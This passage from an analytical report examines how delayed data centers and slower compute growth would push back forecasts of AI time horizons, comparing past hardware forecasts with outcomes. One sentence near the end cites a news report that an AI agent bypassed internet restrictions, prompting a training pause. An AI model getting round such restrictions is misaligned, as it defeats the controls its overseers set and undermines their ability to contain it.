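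The forecaster should then add capacity from projects missing from the list. If those projects add 1 gigawatt, the delay falls to between 1.4 and 3.6 months. The low end of the capacity range assumes that all three groups do badly at once, which is most likely if a common cause, such as a transformer shortage, affects them all.

A list of announced projects is little use for forecasting compute more than about three years ahead. SynMax counts more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity that publicly traded companies have announced for completion in the United States by 2030. Much of it is not yet under construction, and SynMax says dates for such projects are close to guesses. The list also omits unannounced sites, some of which will open by 2030 because a large data center can take less than two years to build. For forecasts that far ahead, it is better to start from past growth and allow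 for a range of slower rates than to adjust each promised date for delays.

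## What delayed compute does to capability forecasts

A one-time delay of six months to all new computing capacity would put AI capabilities at most about six months behind the forecast. If compute instead grew half as fast as expected, AI capabilities would fall another six months behind every year until growth recovered. Late data centers mostly delay compute by a fixed amount of time. The published forecasts with the longest delays, of four to seven years, assume that spending on compute will grow more slowly from about 2028.

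### What developers use compute for

AI developers use compute to train new models, run experiments and serve users. The experiments test ideas for better algorithms, usually on smaller models, and the ideas that work make later training runs more efficient. Serving users brings in money for more chips.

Experiments can use far more compute than training runs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume in one calculation that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that a leading company in 2027 would use 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% for generating training data, about 20% each for training runs and serving customers, and 5 to 10% for AI systems that do research. His forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year.

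The effect of a late data center depends on what the developer planned to use it for. If it was for a training run, the next model is late. If it was for experiments, algorithms improve more slowly and later models are less capable than they would have been. If it was to serve customers, the developer loses revenue but may be able to rent other capacity.

### From compute to time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures their capability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and compute also grew exponentially in those years.

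Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model to connect the two trends. It starts with training:

H = F(A × C)

Here H is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F is whatever function turns this combined "effective compute" into a time horizon.

The next step explains where efficiency comes from. If E is the compute used for experiments, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to:

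E^λ / A^β

More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The constants λ and β set the strength of these two effects. When experimental compute grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency growth settles at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew faster than this, the increasing difficulty would slow its growth, and if it grew more slowly, the extra experiments would speed its growth up.

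Now suppose a developer always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the growth rate of the horizon is:

γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, and they take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Doubling experimental compute as well eventually brings the total increase to about 85%.

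As long as the constants don't change over time, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. This main result doesn't depend on the constants' exact values.

### The test and the forecast

The model predicts that, for a given set of algorithms, each doubling of training compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. For most of the data, they inferred the horizon from benchmark scores. They also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

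This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained most of the variation, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, whatever their size, so some used their training compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised the R-squared to 0.949.

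The fit is good, but two model families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only the link between training compute and the horizon. Because it holds the algorithms fixed, it can't show whether more experiments produce better algorithms.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend predicts.

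The delay is longer at 80% reliability because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown starts. For the same reason, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives only about two years late.

The delays get longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the leveling-off might suggest. In a version of the model that allows for this, the one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

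All of these delays come from OpenAI's plan to increase its spending more slowly, so they would occur even if its suppliers built and delivered everything on time.

### A fixed delay and slower growth

If a developer's compute was due to grow fourfold in a year but all new capacity arrives six months late, then after six months the developer has half the chips it planned. Its researchers can still improve algorithms with the chips they already have. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, so it nearly doubles in six months.

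Effective compute has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 3.7, which puts the developer a little over three months behind, not six. The gap then widens because six months of smaller experiments produce fewer new ideas, but no later milestone arrives more than six months behind schedule.

A six-month delay can still look large when capability is measured on a given date. If horizons double every four months, the delay puts a developer 1.5 doublings behind, so its models can handle tasks only about 35% as long as forecast.

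Halving compute growth for a year also puts the developer six months behind. If horizons normally double every four months, they double three times in a year, but only 1.5 times when compute grows at half the rate. The gap stays at six months if growth then returns to normal, but reaches 18 months if the slowdown lasts three years.

The delay to a particular milestone depends on how much of the path to it falls within the slowdown. The table assumes a horizon of 16 hours today, a doubling time of four months, and a permanent halving of compute growth that begins either now or in a year:

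| Horizon, in full-time work | Wait without a slowdown | Extra wait if growth halves now | Extra wait if growth halves in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| One month (167 hours) | 14 months | 14 months | 1 to 2 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 28 months | 16 months |

Late construction is unlikely to halve the growth of compute, because the average slip would have to lengthen by six months every year (see the formula for growing delays in the previous section). A lasting slowdown is more likely to come from investors spending less, or from the longer lead times of larger projects.

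These calculations also leave out the time it takes to produce a finished model using new chips. A data center that opens in late 2027 may not affect the models people use until 2028.

### Newer figures

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% time horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

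In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% reliability for one model it tested that spring. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the true horizon could be longer.

If the horizon starts at 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches one month around mid-2027. That is two years earlier than the trend date of 2029 and before the slowdown in the original forecast begins. If the faster pace holds, a slowdown from 2028 would hardly delay this milestone, but it could still delay later ones by years.

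OpenAI's reported compute plans have also risen since the 2025 projection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, OpenAI's capacity would multiply by about 2.5 each year, compared with 3 each year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

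The faster growth in horizons is hard to reconcile with the model. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, a developer whose compute was growing fourfold a year would have needed about elevenfold growth a year to cut the doubling time from seven months to four. But Epoch AI expected 2026 to be another year of roughly fourfold growth in computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic.

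Developers may have found better training methods or moved more compute into training. Either would mean that progress depends less strictly on total compute than it does in the model. Alternatively, each unit of compute may now produce more capability than it used to. In that case, slower compute growth would still reduce horizon growth proportionally, but from a faster starting rate.

### What could make the loss smaller

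Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They say their model would stop being accurate if one began. Late data centers would then matter less than when AI systems became good enough researchers to start the process. Late compute could still delay that date, since developers need compute to train those systems.

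The compute-only assumption also leaves out human researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add them to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With them included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers makes little difference because extra staff can improve algorithms but can't replace the chips needed for training.

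The assumption of a constant split between uses is easier to break. Edelman and Ho pointed out that developers can give training a larger share of their compute for a year or two, and think training compute could keep growing fivefold a year in that time. If training starts at a tenth of total compute, and the total grows 2.2-fold a year, training's share has to reach 23% after one year and 52% after two. It would pass 100% in the third year, so training compute can't keep growing this fast for long.

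Moving compute from experiments to training slows algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer raises training from 10% to 20% of its research compute and cuts experiments from 90% to 80%. With the model's constants, its horizon ends up about 30% longer, even after the loss from fewer experiments. If the horizon doubles every four months, this one-time gain offsets about a month and a half of delay.

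Leading developers can also outbid other buyers for chips. Epoch AI finds that they use less than half of all AI compute and are adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole. If many data centers were late, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer more for the sites that opened on time, and smaller customers would bear more of the shortage. Dean expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to grow 1.5-fold a year, on top of growth in the total.

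Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers the extreme case, a national project that puts one organization in charge of American AI compute. It estimates that pooling existing resources alone would move the scaling of training runs forward by about a year, which is longer than most of the data center delays in the record. Competing companies are unlikely to pool their chips voluntarily, but the estimate shows how much the scale of training runs depends on how compute is distributed.

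Algorithmic progress could make up for more of the loss, but nobody has measured it precisely. The estimate of 3.5 times a year has a 95% range of about 2 to 37. A developer waiting for chips would make little progress in the meantime at the low end of that range, while at the high end the wait would hardly matter at first.

Developers can also delay models even when they have plenty of compute. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported a broader pause in September.

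These were safety decisions, and the data centers were still available for other work. If such pauses make new models late, forecasters shouldn't treat the delay as evidence of slow construction or assume that faster construction would have prevented it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several well-known forecasts of AI progress included predictions about hardware for specific dates. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 chapter of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted the size of the largest training clusters, assuming they would grow tenfold every two years. In April 2025, Dean forecast the world's total AI compute.

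| Forecast | Predicted | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, largest cluster in 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000, in September 2024 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2026 | 1 million and 1 gigawatt | About 1 million and 1 gigawatt |
| Aschenbrenner, 2028 | 10 million and 10 gigawatts | 3.7 million and 2.3 gigawatts, planned |
| Dean, world total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 15 to 20 million |
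| Dean, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 50 million, if growth continues |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 100 million | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a one-gigawatt site in 2026 was accurate. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest site, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Epoch AI had New Carlisle slightly ahead, at about 1,037 megawatts. Aschenbrenner's figure also included power for cooling and other equipment, and by that measure both sites were probably above 1.2 gigawatts. His trend was also close at the halfway point. It implied roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and New Carlisle reached that number that month, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest sites.

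Aschenbrenner was predicting clusters for training a single model, while Epoch AI measures whole sites, which may run many jobs for several customers at once. The largest single training runs may therefore have used less compute than he expected, even though the sites were large enough.

His 2028 forecast is almost certainly too high. The largest site planned for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. Even with power for cooling included, that is less than a third of what he predicted. In June, Epoch AI expected the largest site at the start of 2028 to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, 37% of his figure. The shortfall would remain even if every site opened on time, though a developer could narrow it by training one model across several sites.

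Dean's estimate for the end of 2025 was also good. In November 2025, Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers, and it later estimated about 20 million for the end of the year. If the total keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, it will reach 50 million at the end of 2026, a quarter more than Dean forecast. He had expected shortages of packaging and memory to limit growth to 2.25 times a year. However, these figures are for chips sold, and some of those chips may not yet have a building or power.

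The forecasts of what AI would do with the compute were less accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened. Averaged across categories, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. When the group weighted its 15 numerical predictions equally, the average rose to 75%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, and the higher average suggests that these held up better than the others.

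In the same review, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace. The group then allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030, roughly six months to a year later.

Older forecasts were further off about algorithms than about compute. A reader's comment on the review quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who reexamined forecasts by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson and found that they had predicted spending and the price of compute fairly well. But they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and he put the true rate at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition task, where progress was slower than in frontier AI.

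It is too early to judge Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach about 3 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of the decade. A run that size would need about 72 million H100-equivalents working at 40% of peak speed for four months. That is almost 20 times as many as Epoch AI expects at the largest site in January 2028. The largest site could have that many around mid-2030 if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but the power planned for 2028 is already below trend.

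### How much to discount

Forecasters have strong reason to discount buildout plans heavily. Developers miss their dates for 35 to 50% of announced capacity, even when they set those dates only about a year ahead. Experienced builders can slip too. Epoch AI now expects Microsoft to complete the Fairwater campus in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months later than Epoch forecast in November 2025, though Microsoft may also have enlarged the plan. Anyone who counted the whole campus as 2027 capacity would have overestimated that year's compute.

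The case for relying on the trend is also strong. The computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months while Abilene, New Carlisle and many smaller projects ran late. The world's total seems to be growing faster than Dean forecast in one of the best-known scenarios of rapid AI progress. Companies evidently announced enough extra capacity, or moved enough chips between sites, to make up for the delays.

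How much to adjust a capability forecast for delays depends on how the forecaster estimated future compute. In the previous section's project-list example, total compute ended up 1.4 to 3.6 months behind plan, so capabilities would be at most that far behind. A forecast that extrapolates from past growth already includes the usual delays and needs no further adjustment for 2027. The smaller sites planned for 2028 are a reason to consider slower growth after that, which could delay capabilities by much more than a few months.

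For the next year or two, uncertainty about algorithms matters more than uncertainty about construction. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of a month of work takes about 14 months if horizons double every four months, and about 24 if they double every seven. That ten-month difference is longer than the delays at Abilene and New Carlisle combined.
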